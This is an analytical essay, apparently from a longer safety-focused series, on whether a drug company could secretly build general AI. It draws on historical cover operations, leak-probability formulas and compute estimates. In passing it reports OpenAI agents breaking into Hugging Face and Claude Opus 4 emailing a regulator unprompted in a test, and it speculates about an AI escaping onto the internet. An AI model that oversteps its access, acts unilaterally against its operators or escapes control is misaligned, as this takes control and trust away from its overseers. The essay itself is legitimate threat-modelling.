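Some senior staff joined without knowing the programme's purpose. Vladimir Pasechnik, a biologist in Leningrad, accepted an offer in 1974 to run his own laboratory, with an unlimited budget and 400 of the best scientists he could find. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), he thought he was building a centre for basic research and understood its real purpose only once it was running. This made recruitment easier, because people who turned down a job had no secret to reveal. A company could hire chemists in the same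 way, but it could hardly hide from the people training a general AI what they were working on. It might still keep most of them from learning how capable the AI had become.

The KGB also gave the scientists a reason to keep quiet by telling them that the United States was still secretly developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. This was false, since President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but the scientists had no way to check.

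### Suspicion without proof

Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, but the spores had escaped from a military plant. In the Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, Davis said that by the mid-to-late 1980s British intelligence firmly believed the Soviet Union had a large offensive programme. It knew "quite a lot of the bones" but few details about the weapons.

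Many people preferred not to believe that the Soviet Union was cheating. Academics criticised the intelligence services for saying so, and in 1979 a senior British official called the biological threat nebulous. The United States and its allies had closed intelligence desks after giving up their own weapons or signing the convention. A new generation also thought such weapons didn't work, assuming that the Americans would otherwise have kept them. Biopreparat benefited from outsiders' assumptions, as DeepSeek did before January 2025.

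Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989. (Zilinskas gives March, but Davis, who helped debrief Pasechnik, says autumn.) He ran one of Biopreparat's main research institutes and described a nationwide network that had been working since the early 1970s. Davis was most alarmed that part of the programme was strategic, meaning it was designed to strike whole populations with diseases such as plague and smallpox. In April 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention.

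In January 1991 a small British and American team spent two weeks visiting four Biopreparat sites. Thanks to Pasechnik, the visitors knew what to look for, but their hosts had long known they were coming. The sites were spotless. The hosts used up time with speeches, banned filming, and took any photographs themselves. At one institute the team entered a steel chamber where the hosts said the light didn't work. When someone handed Davis a torch, a Soviet official grabbed his hand and wouldn't let go until an interpreter intervened. Davis asked about dents in the steel door, which he thought came from explosive tests, and was told that workmen had hammered the door to make it fit.

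Most of the equipment was easier to explain, because a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses for a weapon needs much of what a vaccine laboratory needs. One site had a system for predicting how tiny particles drift over towns and hills, and its staff said they used it to study pollution from chimneys. When the hosts had no civilian explanation, they said the work was defensive. Davis adds that a commercial cover let officials refuse to show something because it was "commercially secret". A real drug company would have a stronger right to refuse on those grounds.

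What Davis saw convinced him, but the Soviets didn't admit to the programme during the visit. He had already argued for years that it existed, and he acknowledges that critics saw him as a Cold War warrior. But Alibek, who was on the Soviet side, confirms that the programme was still running during the inspections and that the Soviets covered up the evidence as well as they could.

An inspector would have less physical evidence of a secret AI project than of a germ-weapons programme. A germ-weapons institute needs animals and test chambers, and explosions leave dents in the chambers. A cluster of chips looks the same whether it is training a general AI or a program that predicts how proteins fold.

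The cover failed in 1992, when President Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet programme had existed and ordered it to stop. The same year Alibek moved to the United States and gave American officials what he calls their first comprehensive picture of the programme. His evidence also convinced Britain and the United States that the work had continued after Yeltsin took over, and they were still challenging Russia about it in 1993. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have gone back to saying that the programme was purely defensive.

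### A mining ship that never mined

The CIA had a harder object to hide. In 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles sank in nearly 17,000 feet of water in the Pacific, northwest of Hawaii. The agency wanted to raise a 1,750-ton piece of it. According to *The Glomar Explorer* (2012), in the CIA's journal, nobody had salvaged a ship from deeper than 245 feet before. Bennett (2024) reports that the agency first put the chance of success at 10 percent.

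The job required a ship 618 feet long, with a giant claw that it could lower on miles of pipe. Since the CIA couldn't hide the ship, it lied about what the ship was for. The billionaire Howard Hughes agreed to pretend that he owned the ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, and would use it to collect manganese nodules, which are lumps of metal ore on the ocean floor.

The Glomar Explorer's cover was deep-sea mining because the industry was in its infancy and might be very profitable, according to a May 1974 memo to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger quoted by Gizmodo. Few people therefore knew what a mining ship should look like or cost, and nobody expected one to make money yet. AI drug discovery has had some of the same advantages, as Isomorphic's $7.7 billion shows.

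Hughes himself was also part of the cover. He was rich enough to buy such a ship, and so eccentric and secretive that people weren't surprised when he wouldn't discuss it. The Press' *New sources say C.I.A. attempt to grab Soviet sub. failed* (1976) credits his eccentricity and his willingness to pose as the owner with shielding the mission for nearly four years.

In August 1974 the Glomar Explorer lifted part of the submarine while Soviet crews watched from ships nearby. The crews didn't understand what they were seeing, although Invention & Technology's *Top Secret* reports that somebody had already sent the Soviet embassy an anonymous warning. Transcripts described by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser show that Soviet officials were later deeply embarrassed by this failure.

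It is unclear how many people knew the Glomar Explorer's real purpose, but the total was probably at least several hundred. The ship carried a crew of about 160, many of whom had to handle the wreck, and the engineers who designed the claw needed to know what it would pick up. In the State Department, the CIA at first meant to clear only one or two people beyond those who handled the papers, according to a diplomat's oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST). He says he got that number raised.

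### How the newspapers got the story

The secret began to leak before the ship reached the wreck. A press report that the CIA later released says a New York Times reporter learned some details in late 1973. In June 1974, burglars broke into one of Hughes's offices, and the local police were brought into the investigation. Time's *The Great Submarine Snatch* recounts that the Los Angeles Times eventually heard a garbled version from a tipster. In early February 1975, the newspaper published a story that put the submarine in the wrong ocean.

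William Colby, the director of the CIA, wanted to send the ship back that summer for the rest of the submarine. He asked editors not to pursue the story, for national security reasons, and most held back for more than five weeks. The columnist Jack Anderson broke the silence on 18 March. Aid's *Project Azorian* records that Seymour Hersh's account appeared in The New York Times on 19 March. The second trip never took place.

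Colby then persuaded the government to say nothing. When the journalist Harriet Ann Phillippi asked for documents about his efforts to stop the reporting, the CIA replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" any connection with the ship. A court upheld that answer, according to Unredacted (2012), a blog about government records, and American agencies still use it.

Hughes's fame helped to fool the Soviet navy, but it also brought burglars and reporters to his companies. A drug company with a famous founder could attract similar attention, even from people with no interest in AI.

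### The Manhattan Project

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo writes that the American atomic bomb programme of the Second World War stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He likewise expects China's government to find out about a secret American AGI whether or not the American public does. By AGI he means a system at least as good as the best person at every intellectual task, which is a stricter standard than general AI.

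The Manhattan Project was kept secret from nearly all of Congress. Officials told a handful of congressional leaders in 1944 because they needed help getting the project's money approved without questions. Harry Truman, who as a senator led an investigation into wasteful war spending, asked about the project's factories in 1943 but dropped the matter at the Secretary of War's request. He learned what they were for only after he became president in April 1945. By then, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall had passed information about the bomb's design to Soviet intelligence. Stalin already knew about the bomb when Truman told him that July that the United States had a powerful new weapon.

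Unlike a newspaper, Soviet intelligence had every reason to keep what it knew to itself, so the project stayed secret from almost everyone else even though its security had failed completely against the Soviet government. If a foreign state found out about a drug company's hidden AI, it might likewise try to steal the system and say nothing, and the owners would go on believing that their cover had worked.

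### What the three cases have in common

| | Biopreparat | Glomar Explorer | Manhattan Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of the secret | About 15 years, to Pasechnik's defection | About 5 years, 1970–75 | About 3 years, 1942–45 |
| People involved | 32,000 to 50,000, few with the whole picture | Probably at least several hundred who knew | About 125,000 at the peak, most ignorant of the purpose |
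| People it deceived | Foreign governments and some of its own recruits | The Soviet navy and the public | The public and nearly all of Congress |
| Where secrecy failed first | Western analysts suspected a weapons programme | A reporter learned some details | Soviet spies learned the design |
| What ended it | Defections, then Yeltsin's admission | A burglary, then the press | The United States dropped the bomb and announced it |

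Biopreparat's cover lasted three times as long as the Glomar Explorer's, with perhaps a hundred times as many people involved. The number of people affects the chance of a leak, but it can't explain the differences in how long the covers lasted.

An employee gave away Biopreparat's secret, and a break-in started the exposure of the Glomar Explorer's. Outsiders did not discover either secret by studying the business used as cover. Soviet sailors watched the Glomar Explorer at work and learned nothing, and trained inspectors walked through Biopreparat but could not prove their case. A drug company might therefore fool analysts and visitors for a long time and still be exposed by one unhappy researcher.

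A company would also lack most of the powers that kept the Soviet programme secret for so long. The Soviet state could imprison anyone who talked, decided who could go abroad, and controlled every newspaper at home. Pasechnik had to wait for a work trip to France before he could defect. An employee of an American or British biotech firm could go to a newspaper at any time, and the firm could legally do no more than dismiss him and take him to court. The CIA had less power over its own citizens than the KGB had, and its cover lasted a third as long. Even so, Colby could ask editors to protect national security, and they would respond differently to a chief executive who asked them to protect his drug company.

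Neither cover had to make a profit. The US government paid for the Glomar Explorer, so the ship could sail for years without selling any manganese. Biopreparat's medicines didn't have to outsell those of competitors. A private company would not have a government to fund its cover business.

The company would have some advantages over Biopreparat. It might need dozens or hundreds of people rather than tens of thousands. Foreign intelligence services were looking for Soviet weapons, but hardly anyone suspects a mid-sized drug firm of hiding a general AI. And no treaty bans general AI, so the company's staff might feel less guilty than people who were preparing to spread plague, though they could come to feel just as guilty if they decided the AI was dangerous.

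### Covers that never failed

Historians can write about these programmes only because their secrets came out. A cover that never fails leaves no defector's memoir or newspaper story. Suppose governments and companies had set up 40 large commercial covers since 1945, and 30 of them had never come to light. A historian who studied the other ten would see that all had failed and might conclude that such covers always fail, when the true failure rate was 25 percent.

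Part of the Soviet programme shows that this is a real problem. In an earlier article, Zilinskas points out that the defectors and memoirists described only the supposedly civilian side. The Ministry of Defence ran its own secret laboratories on closed bases, and foreign inspectors have never seen them. Most of what happened there is still secret, even though Biopreparat's commercial cover failed. Outsiders don't even know how big the military part was. Zilinskas calls it the larger and more important one, while Davis gives it 15,000 people, less than a third of his figure for Biopreparat.

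A business cover can last much longer than Biopreparat did. In 2020 The Washington Post revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, in 1970. For decades the company made a profit selling foreign governments rigged machines that let the two agencies read their messages. Rumours had circulated since the 1990s, but the CIA kept its ownership hidden until it sold its stake in 2018. A list of failed covers compiled in 2019 would have left out Crypto AG.

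The historical record also omits covers that failed almost at once. Biopreparat and the Glomar Explorer became famous because they were huge and lasted for years. Histories don't mention a founder who confides in one chemist, is refused and drops the plan.

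## How many people would have to keep silent

Whether the drug-discovery company could meet condition 2, that the people who know stay silent, depends on how many people have to know and how likely each is to reveal the secret. A founder who has told one chemist has only one person to worry about, but AI companies build frontier models with hundreds or thousands of people, any of whom could talk.

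### The people behind a frontier model

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, according to Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*. By 30 September 2026 it had about 5,300, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

Many of these people don't build models. Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers* reports that Barron's counted 800 engineers at the two companies who work inside customers' businesses, most hired within the past year. A company that hides its AI has no customers for it, so it doesn't need these engineers or AI sales staff.

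The lists of contributors that developers publish with their models are a better guide. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 has 31 authors, DeepSeek's paper on V3 lists about 200 people, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000. Google probably credits many people who made small contributions. DeepSeek's list is more useful here because the company was fairly small.

Some of the people who would notice a large AI project work for other companies. According to iProUP's *Anthropic supera a Apple y Meta con u$s6,6 millones de ingresos* (2026), Anthropic rents much of its computing, so many of the people who run its hardware are not its employees. Those people can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long.

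Developers also pay outside experts to write and grade training examples. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a Dwarkesh Patel podcast episode about whether AI could soon improve itself without much human help, Patel says that data from human experts probably underlies most of today's progress. If he is right, the need for experts would make the drug company's secret harder to keep. Nobody would wonder why it was paying chemists to write chemistry problems. But a general AI might also need problems from lawyers, accountants and programmers, and they would all know what a drug company had paid them to write.

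### Who would actually know

Most of these people would not know the secret. A technician who replaces broken chips knows that the company owns a lot of chips, and a chemist knows that the molecules she receives are unusually good. Neither knows that the system designing the molecules can also draft a contract or write software. They might work it out if they talked over lunch, as staff at Biopreparat worked out things their managers had kept from them.

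Work on a general AI is harder to compartmentalize than work on a weapons programme, because anyone who can type questions into the AI can find out within minutes that it can do more than chemistry. To keep the secret from its chemists, the company would have to give them a program that accepts only a protein and returns only molecules. Confining the AI requires a similar restriction anyway, and in this case the restriction also helps conceal it.

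The researchers who train and test the model, the executives who direct them, and whoever approves the spending would have to keep silent. Fifty people seems a reasonable guess for a very disciplined company, since Safe Superintelligence employs about that many in total. The number would be closer to 200 with DeepSeek's approach.

People who leave the company still know its secret. *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic recruited co-founders of both OpenAI and xAI, among other senior people. When researchers move between rivals this often, a secret first known to 50 people soon spreads to others.

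### A formula for leaks

David Robert Grimes, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, published a formula for how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to show that some popular conspiracy theories are unworkable. If the big drug companies were suppressing a cure for cancer, he estimated that about 714,000 employees would have to know.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, supposes that *N* people know a secret and that each has a small chance *p* of revealing it in any one year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that all of them keep it for a year is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one does not is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Grimes treats this second quantity as the average number of leaks per year. The chance *L* that the secret has come out after *t* years is then

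*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ]).

The formula has a small flaw. The part in square brackets is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, but a large group could leak several times a year. Even if a million careless people knew the secret, the formula would give only a 63 percent chance of a leak in the first year. If people act independently, the simpler formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺᵗ avoids this limit. With *p* = 0.001, both formulas give a 22 percent chance that a group of 50 leaks within five years. For a group of 1,000, Grimes's formula gives 96 percent and the simpler one 99 percent.

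Grimes also made a more serious mistake, which he corrected five weeks later. He had used the same formula for groups that shrink over time, simply putting in the number of people left at each date. In one of his examples, 5,000 people know a secret and half of them disappear every ten years. The chance that the secret had come out rose to 12 percent after 14 years and then fell, which is impossible, because nobody can take back a leak. The version in Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, adds up the risk from every moment since the secret began:

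*L* = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁽ˢ⁾] d*s*),

where *N*(*s*) is the number of people who know at time *s*. In the same example the chance now climbs toward about 30 percent and never falls. When the number of people stays constant, the two versions are identical, so his main conclusions survive.

The correction matters for the drug company because the number of people who know its secret would grow. If it always employs 50 people who know, but replaces 15 percent of them every year, 87 or 88 people will know after five years. With *p* = 0.001, counting former employees raises the chance of a leak over those five years from 22 to 28 percent.

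### Where the leak rate comes from

Grimes estimated *p* from three real secrets that insiders exposed. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated *p* from that. Edward Snowden revealed the PRISM programme, through which America's National Security Agency (NSA) spied on internet users. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. Frederic Whitehurst revealed bad science in the FBI's forensic laboratory.

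| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years it lasted | Yearly chance of a leak per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

The highest estimate is 60 times the lowest, so the answer depends heavily on which one is used. The next table applies Grimes's formula to a secret that must last five years. The third row uses a figure chosen only for illustration, and the last row recalculates the FBI case with far fewer people.

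| Yearly chance of a leak per person | 50 people | 1,000 people | 5,300 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000041 (Grimes's lowest) | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.000245 (Grimes's highest) | 6% | 66% | 97% |
| 0.001 (illustrative) | 22% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.0044 (FBI case, 28 people) | 63% | 99% | 99% |

The first row implies that Anthropic's entire staff would have a 90 percent chance of keeping a secret for five years. This is very hard to believe, and it results from how Grimes counted. For PRISM he used the NSA's total staff, although he says that far fewer people probably knew about the programme. If the real number was 300, *p* is a hundred times higher. For Tuskegee he used the present officer staff of the whole Public Health Service, although the study mainly involved one much smaller division. For the FBI he counted the whole forensic staff of 500, although only 28 examiners did the hair analysis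 at the centre of the scandal. Whitehurst complained about much more than hair, so the right number is surely above 28, but it may be below 500.

Grimes overcounted deliberately, because a low *p* favours the conspirators and he wanted to show that a faked moon landing would come out even if they were extremely good at keeping secrets. That was sensible for his purpose, but anyone who uses his main estimate to judge whether a small group could succeed will be too optimistic about the drug company's chances.

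Grimes's choice of cases biases his estimate of *p* upward, since it leaves out secrets that were still safe in 2016, such as Crypto AG's. He admits that this might make *p* too high but thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it. He may be right about PRISM, but nobody can check this in general because there is no list of the secrets that lasted.

The formula also gives everyone the same *p*, but people differ a lot. One resentful researcher with a 10 percent chance of talking each year adds about as much risk as a hundred loyal colleagues with a 0.1 percent chance each. The risk also changes with events. In a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes describes leaking as memoryless, meaning that a secret's past doesn't affect its risk next year. That seems wrong for a hidden AI, because its makers would probably become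 more inclined to talk if it did something frightening or if a rival took credit for the same achievement.

Money could make staff more loyal. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports that shares made up nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's recent personnel costs. Tiền Phong, citing Hill.com, a firm that tracks private shareholdings, reports that about 96 percent of the company's employees hold more than $1 million in shares. Hill.com's founder says that few people leave, because they know what they would give up. These employees might also lose money by leaking bad news about Anthropic. The drug company could pay in shares too, but secrecy would hold their price down, so its employees might get rich by leaking good news.

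For a constant group of 50 to have a 90 percent chance of keeping the secret for five years, each member's yearly chance of leaking it (*p*) would have to be below about 0.0004, or one leak for every 2,300 person-years. A company that chose its people very carefully might manage this, and it would be much easier with fewer people.

### A small team with a new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, argued in 2025 that the first general AI will probably come from a small group that hardly anyone is watching. He uses a strict test for general AI, which is whether it can start a company and build it into a billion-dollar business without human help. He thinks language models will never pass this test, and he expects an AI that does to use a different learning method, closer to that of the human brain.

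Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It consists largely of one structure repeated about 100 million times, which suggests to him that a single learning method handles vision, language and planning. A genome of about 25,000 genes has to hold the instructions for building the cortex and the rest of the body. People have also invented farming, computers and rockets using nearly the same brain as their ancestors on the savannah, who needed none of these things. He concludes that there is a powerful and fairly simple learning method that nobody has discovered yet.

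He guesses that this method would need about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card provides, both to train the AI and to run it. Training would take less than a thousandth of the computing used for the largest language models in 2022. He thinks that once the method started to do impressive things, turning it into superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. With *p* = 0.001, Grimes's formula gives them about a 3 percent chance of a leak in that time.

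If Byrnes is right, the drug company's first four conditions all become much easier to meet. But he thinks researchers are moving toward the new method collectively, by publishing small experiments and code, and that tens of thousands of groups could use it once they knew how it worked. The company would have to find the last missing piece and hope nobody else found it soon afterwards.

The AI that Byrnes describes would also be harder to confine. It keeps learning after its training, so it could later work out things it did not know when its makers tested it. That makes it especially unsuitable for a company that relies on its AI's ignorance. Byrnes considers it quite likely that such a system would escape onto the internet before anyone had put it to work.

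Byrnes concedes that technologies that could make a lot of money rarely appear all at once, though he points to Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases as exceptions. One commenter expects developers to have a weaker version of the new method first and to combine it with language models, which would make progress more gradual. Another doubts that a gaming card would be enough, because storing each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections as one byte would take the memory of 1,250 H100s. The commenter admits that this comparison is very rough. Byrnes also describes his own figure as a guess that depends on his opinions about what the brain computes, which most AI safety researchers don't share.

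*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, suggests a different problem. Alexander is arguing against people who feel safe because they think general AI requires a new method. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance that a method which has led for *T* years will lead for at least another *s* years is *T*/(*T* + *s*). Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, nine years before he wrote. The chance that no equally important advance arrives within three more years is

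9/(9 + 3) = 75 percent,

which leaves a 25 percent chance that one does. When it arrives, he argues, the big AI companies will already have the computers to exploit it, and any company willing to bet on it could quickly train models the size of a human brain.

Alexander doesn't discuss small teams or secrecy, and Lindy's law is a weak basis for a forecast. Still, if he is right about the big companies, a small team would lose its lead soon after anyone else learned how its method worked. It could stay ahead only if it kept both the AI and the method secret and was lucky enough that nobody else discovered the method. Some readers doubt that chips built for today's models would suit a very different method. If they didn't, the big companies would take longer to catch up.

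Alexander also thinks that the big companies won't risk pursuing new methods while language models keep improving as they grow. If a small team at the drug company believed in a different method, it might therefore have the idea to itself for a few years. This is probably the version of the scenario most favourable to condition 2, but it depends on a method that nobody has shown to exist.

### Replacing the staff with AI

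The drug company could instead build its AI in the usual way and then use it to replace people who might talk. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* makes the case for this by comparison with an imagined secret laboratory in North Korea, where nobody can leave and managers monitor every conversation. People work badly under such conditions, but an AI company could easily impose them on AI workers. The company can read everything they write and erase what they remember, and they have no legal right to object. A handful of scientists might direct thousands of AI workers.

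Even so, the author considers a secret intelligence explosion somewhat unlikely. One reviewer doubted that AI companies would change so fast, because they have a lot of inertia and care what their employees want. The author thought this was reasonable but not very important. A commenter replied that the evidence so far counts against secrecy, and that if only one or two companies could produce the breakthrough, governments would know which ones to police. The point about policing doesn't apply to the drug company, since nobody would think to police it.

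AI workers can reduce the number of people who must keep the secret only after someone has built them, and the people who build the first capable version know about it. Suppose that 200 people build it and the company then dismisses 150 of them because the AI can do their jobs. All 200 still know. With *p* = 0.001, the chance of a leak over the next five years is about 60 percent, the same as if everyone had stayed, and the dismissed workers may well be angry, which would make a leak more likely. The company could avoid this by starting with AI workers that somebody else built. Several developers let anyone download their models, so a small firm can already run capable programming assistants on its own machines, but so can its rivals.

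AI companies still needed many people in 2026. Anthropic said in September that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Those figures came from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work Claude led. OpenAI also said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", but Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took the system four to eight hours.

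An outside test had a similar result. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Anthropic's growth also suggests that AI has not yet replaced its staff. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026, yet its headcount has grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024. Some of the new staff work in sales, so this is weak evidence about research. But the share of work that Claude leads rose very quickly in six months, so a company might need far fewer researchers in 2028 than it does now.

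AI workers may not keep secrets well either. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. An AI might also inform on its owner deliberately. In a test described in Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, the model worked for an invented drug company and had been told to act boldly in line with its values. When it found evidence of falsified trial data, it emailed the regulator. An AI confined to ranking molecules could not send such an email, but one running the company's research might find a way.

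### Whether anyone would believe an insider

Grimes assumes that a single leak is enough to expose a secret. His own examples show that exposure depends heavily on who hears the leak and what proof they get. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI over about five years, and they ignored him. People raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, but it went on until 1972. Snowden had documents, and newspapers published them within weeks.

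An employee who said that a drug company had secretly built a general AI would sound like a crank. The last well-known insider to make a similarly strange claim was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that the company's LaMDA language model was sentient. He published long conversations with the model as evidence, but most experts thought these showed a program imitating human writing, and Google fired him. No transcript could have proved that LaMDA was sentient. General ability is easier to test, because a sceptic can give the AI a task and see what happens.

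But outsiders can't give tasks to a hidden model. If the employee published its answers, sceptics would say a public chatbot had written them, and in 2026 that would often be a reasonable guess. A commenter on the essay about secret intelligence explosions suggested that an insider would need logs of the AI doing research, copies of the research it had produced, or a large amount of internal correspondence. The essay's author found this persuasive and became somewhat more hopeful that insiders could convince people. Another commenter pointed out that a company could discredit real leaks more easily if people had already heard many false ones.

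For a drug company, financial records might be the best evidence. A journalist can't easily judge whether a transcript is real, but she can ask a supplier whether it sold the equipment listed on an invoice. She can also ask why a cancer drug company paid for ten thousand questions about contract law. Journalists would need a reason to start asking, though, and one former employee's strange story might not be enough, even if the law protected her for telling it.

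Grimes's formula can include this doubt. If people believe only one leak in four, the effective *p* falls from 0.001 to 0.00025, and the chance that 50 people fail to keep the secret for five years falls from 22 to 6 percent. For 1,000 people, the chance falls only to 67 percent. Even this calculation makes the company look safer than it would be, because a second employee with the same story would make people take the first one seriously.

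### How often AI companies leak

AI companies leak a lot, though mostly about money and plans. The reported revenue figures for Anthropic and OpenAI came from unnamed sources, and newspapers wrote about Project Prometheus and its fundraising before the company announced either. These leaks are weak evidence of how well AI researchers keep technical secrets, because bankers and investors also knew the leaked facts.

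Reuters reported a more relevant leak in November 2023, a few days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Two unnamed people said OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery, which some of them connected with a project called Q\*. The Verge then quoted a source who said the board had never received such a letter. After returning as CEO, Altman called the story an "unfortunate leak" and declined to explain it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers and that probably grew out of this work. Outsiders had known the project's name for ten months before that, but could not tell whether it had worked.

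OpenAI had about 770 employees when the story came out. Suppose 300 of them had known about Q\* for half a year, and the secret had an even chance of lasting that long. Then (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰ = 0.5, so *p* is about 0.0046. That is more than a thousand times Grimes's lowest estimate and close to the estimate from the FBI's 28 examiners. With that figure, a secret kept by 50 people would have about a 64 percent chance of leaking within five years. The assumptions are guesses, and Q\* is an unfair example because people know about it only through the leak. OpenAI was also in a fight over who would run it, which is when people are most likely to talk to reporters.

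Companies also reveal secrets by accident, even when their employees are loyal. In March 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a then-unreleased model, where anyone on the internet could find it. A drug company secretly building general AI would have no reason to draft such an announcement, but it could expose other documents in the same way.

Some employees take secrets without going public. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI hardware and software. They said he had started copying them in May 2022 and had secretly been working with Chinese companies. Counts based on news stories miss such leaks until someone is caught, so the true leak rate must be higher than the published one.

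Safe Superintelligence's silence about its methods is only weak evidence that a small group can keep a secret. The company grew from about 20 employees to just over 50 between early 2025 and August 2026, which comes to roughly 50 person-years of silence. Even if *p* were 0.01, ten times the illustrative figure, there would be about a 61 percent chance of no leak over that many person-years. At that leak rate, 50 people would have a 14 percent chance of keeping a secret for five years.

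## Whether the chips and the electricity could be hidden

Even if 50 people keep quiet about a general AI, the equipment they need to train it could expose them. Chip sellers know who their customers are, large buildings show up in satellite images, and a power company knows how much electricity each customer uses. Condition 3 was that the equipment passes as ordinary for the cover business, so secrecy depends partly on how many chips a drug company can own before anyone finds it strange.

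### What drug companies already own

Drug companies boast about their computers. *Why Big Pharma is chasing the industry's most-powerful supercomputer* (Pecci, 2026) describes a race among the largest of them. Eli Lilly said in October 2025 that it would build the most powerful supercomputer owned by any drug company. Roche announced a larger number of chips in March 2026, and in July Bristol Myers Squibb claimed that its own planned system would be the most powerful.

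Roche (2026) reports that it has 2,176 NVIDIA Blackwell chips on its own sites in the United States and Europe, and more than 3,500 including those it uses in the cloud. Lilly's machine, LillyPod, has 1,016 chips of a faster Blackwell type. NVIDIA says that it took four months to assemble and that Lilly opened it with a ribbon-cutting in Indianapolis. Bristol Myers Squibb is adding eight systems, each with 72 chips from the next generation, according to NVIDIA's *Bristol Myers Squibb Building Life Science Industry's Most Advanced AI Factory*. Recursion Pharmaceuticals, a smaller firm that looks for drugs with AI, has a machine with 504 H100s. Buntz (2026) recalls in *Roche claims pharma's largest GPU footprint at NVIDIA's flagship GTC event* that Recursion called it the largest in the industry when unveiling it in May 2024.

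These chips differ in speed. One of Lilly's chips does the work of about 2.25 H100s in training, going by figures in R&D World's *Six months in, Lilly says its supercomputer is starting to change*, so LillyPod is worth about 2,300 H100-equivalents. If Roche's chips are about as fast, Roche can use roughly 7,900 H100-equivalents, of which it owns 4,900. OpenAI has about 1.7 million, more than 200 times Roche's total, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks how much computing AI companies have.

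The number of chips considered normal for a drug company has risen very quickly. Thomas Fuchs, Lilly's chief AI officer, joined only in 2024 and remembers the company having about eight chips for research, then 100, and then the supercomputer. Between May 2024 and March 2026, the largest announced cluster in the industry grew almost sixteenfold, though Roche's figure includes rented chips and Recursion's doesn't. In 2023, a drug company would have had to explain a purchase of 5,000 H100s, but by 2026 such a purchase would have been normal enough to announce publicly.

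Outsiders also don't know what a cluster like this should produce. Buntz notes that none of these companies has publicly linked a specific drug in human trials to its hardware, and a Lilly executive told CNBC that the benefits would probably arrive around 2030. The secret company could therefore run 2,000 chips for several years, have few results to show, and still look much like the rest of the industry.

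### How long a training run would take

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training keeps a chip busy for only part of the time, so suppose the company gets 40 percent of that. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, 10,000 chips would do

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is about nine times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, but far less than that of Grok 4, the largest training run that people outside the AI companies know much about. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. The table shows how long a run of that size would take on three clusters. It assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other overheads, and a building cost of $50,000 per chip. The building cost comes from Epoch AI's figures for a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic, which put it at $35 billion for the equivalent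 of 700,000 H100s.

| H100s | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Power | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 years | 1.4 MW | $50 million |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 14 MW | $500 million |
| 100,000 | 145 days | 140 MW | $5 billion |

The largest of these clusters would use about as much electricity as 120,000 American homes and cost nearly two-thirds of what Isomorphic Labs has raised.

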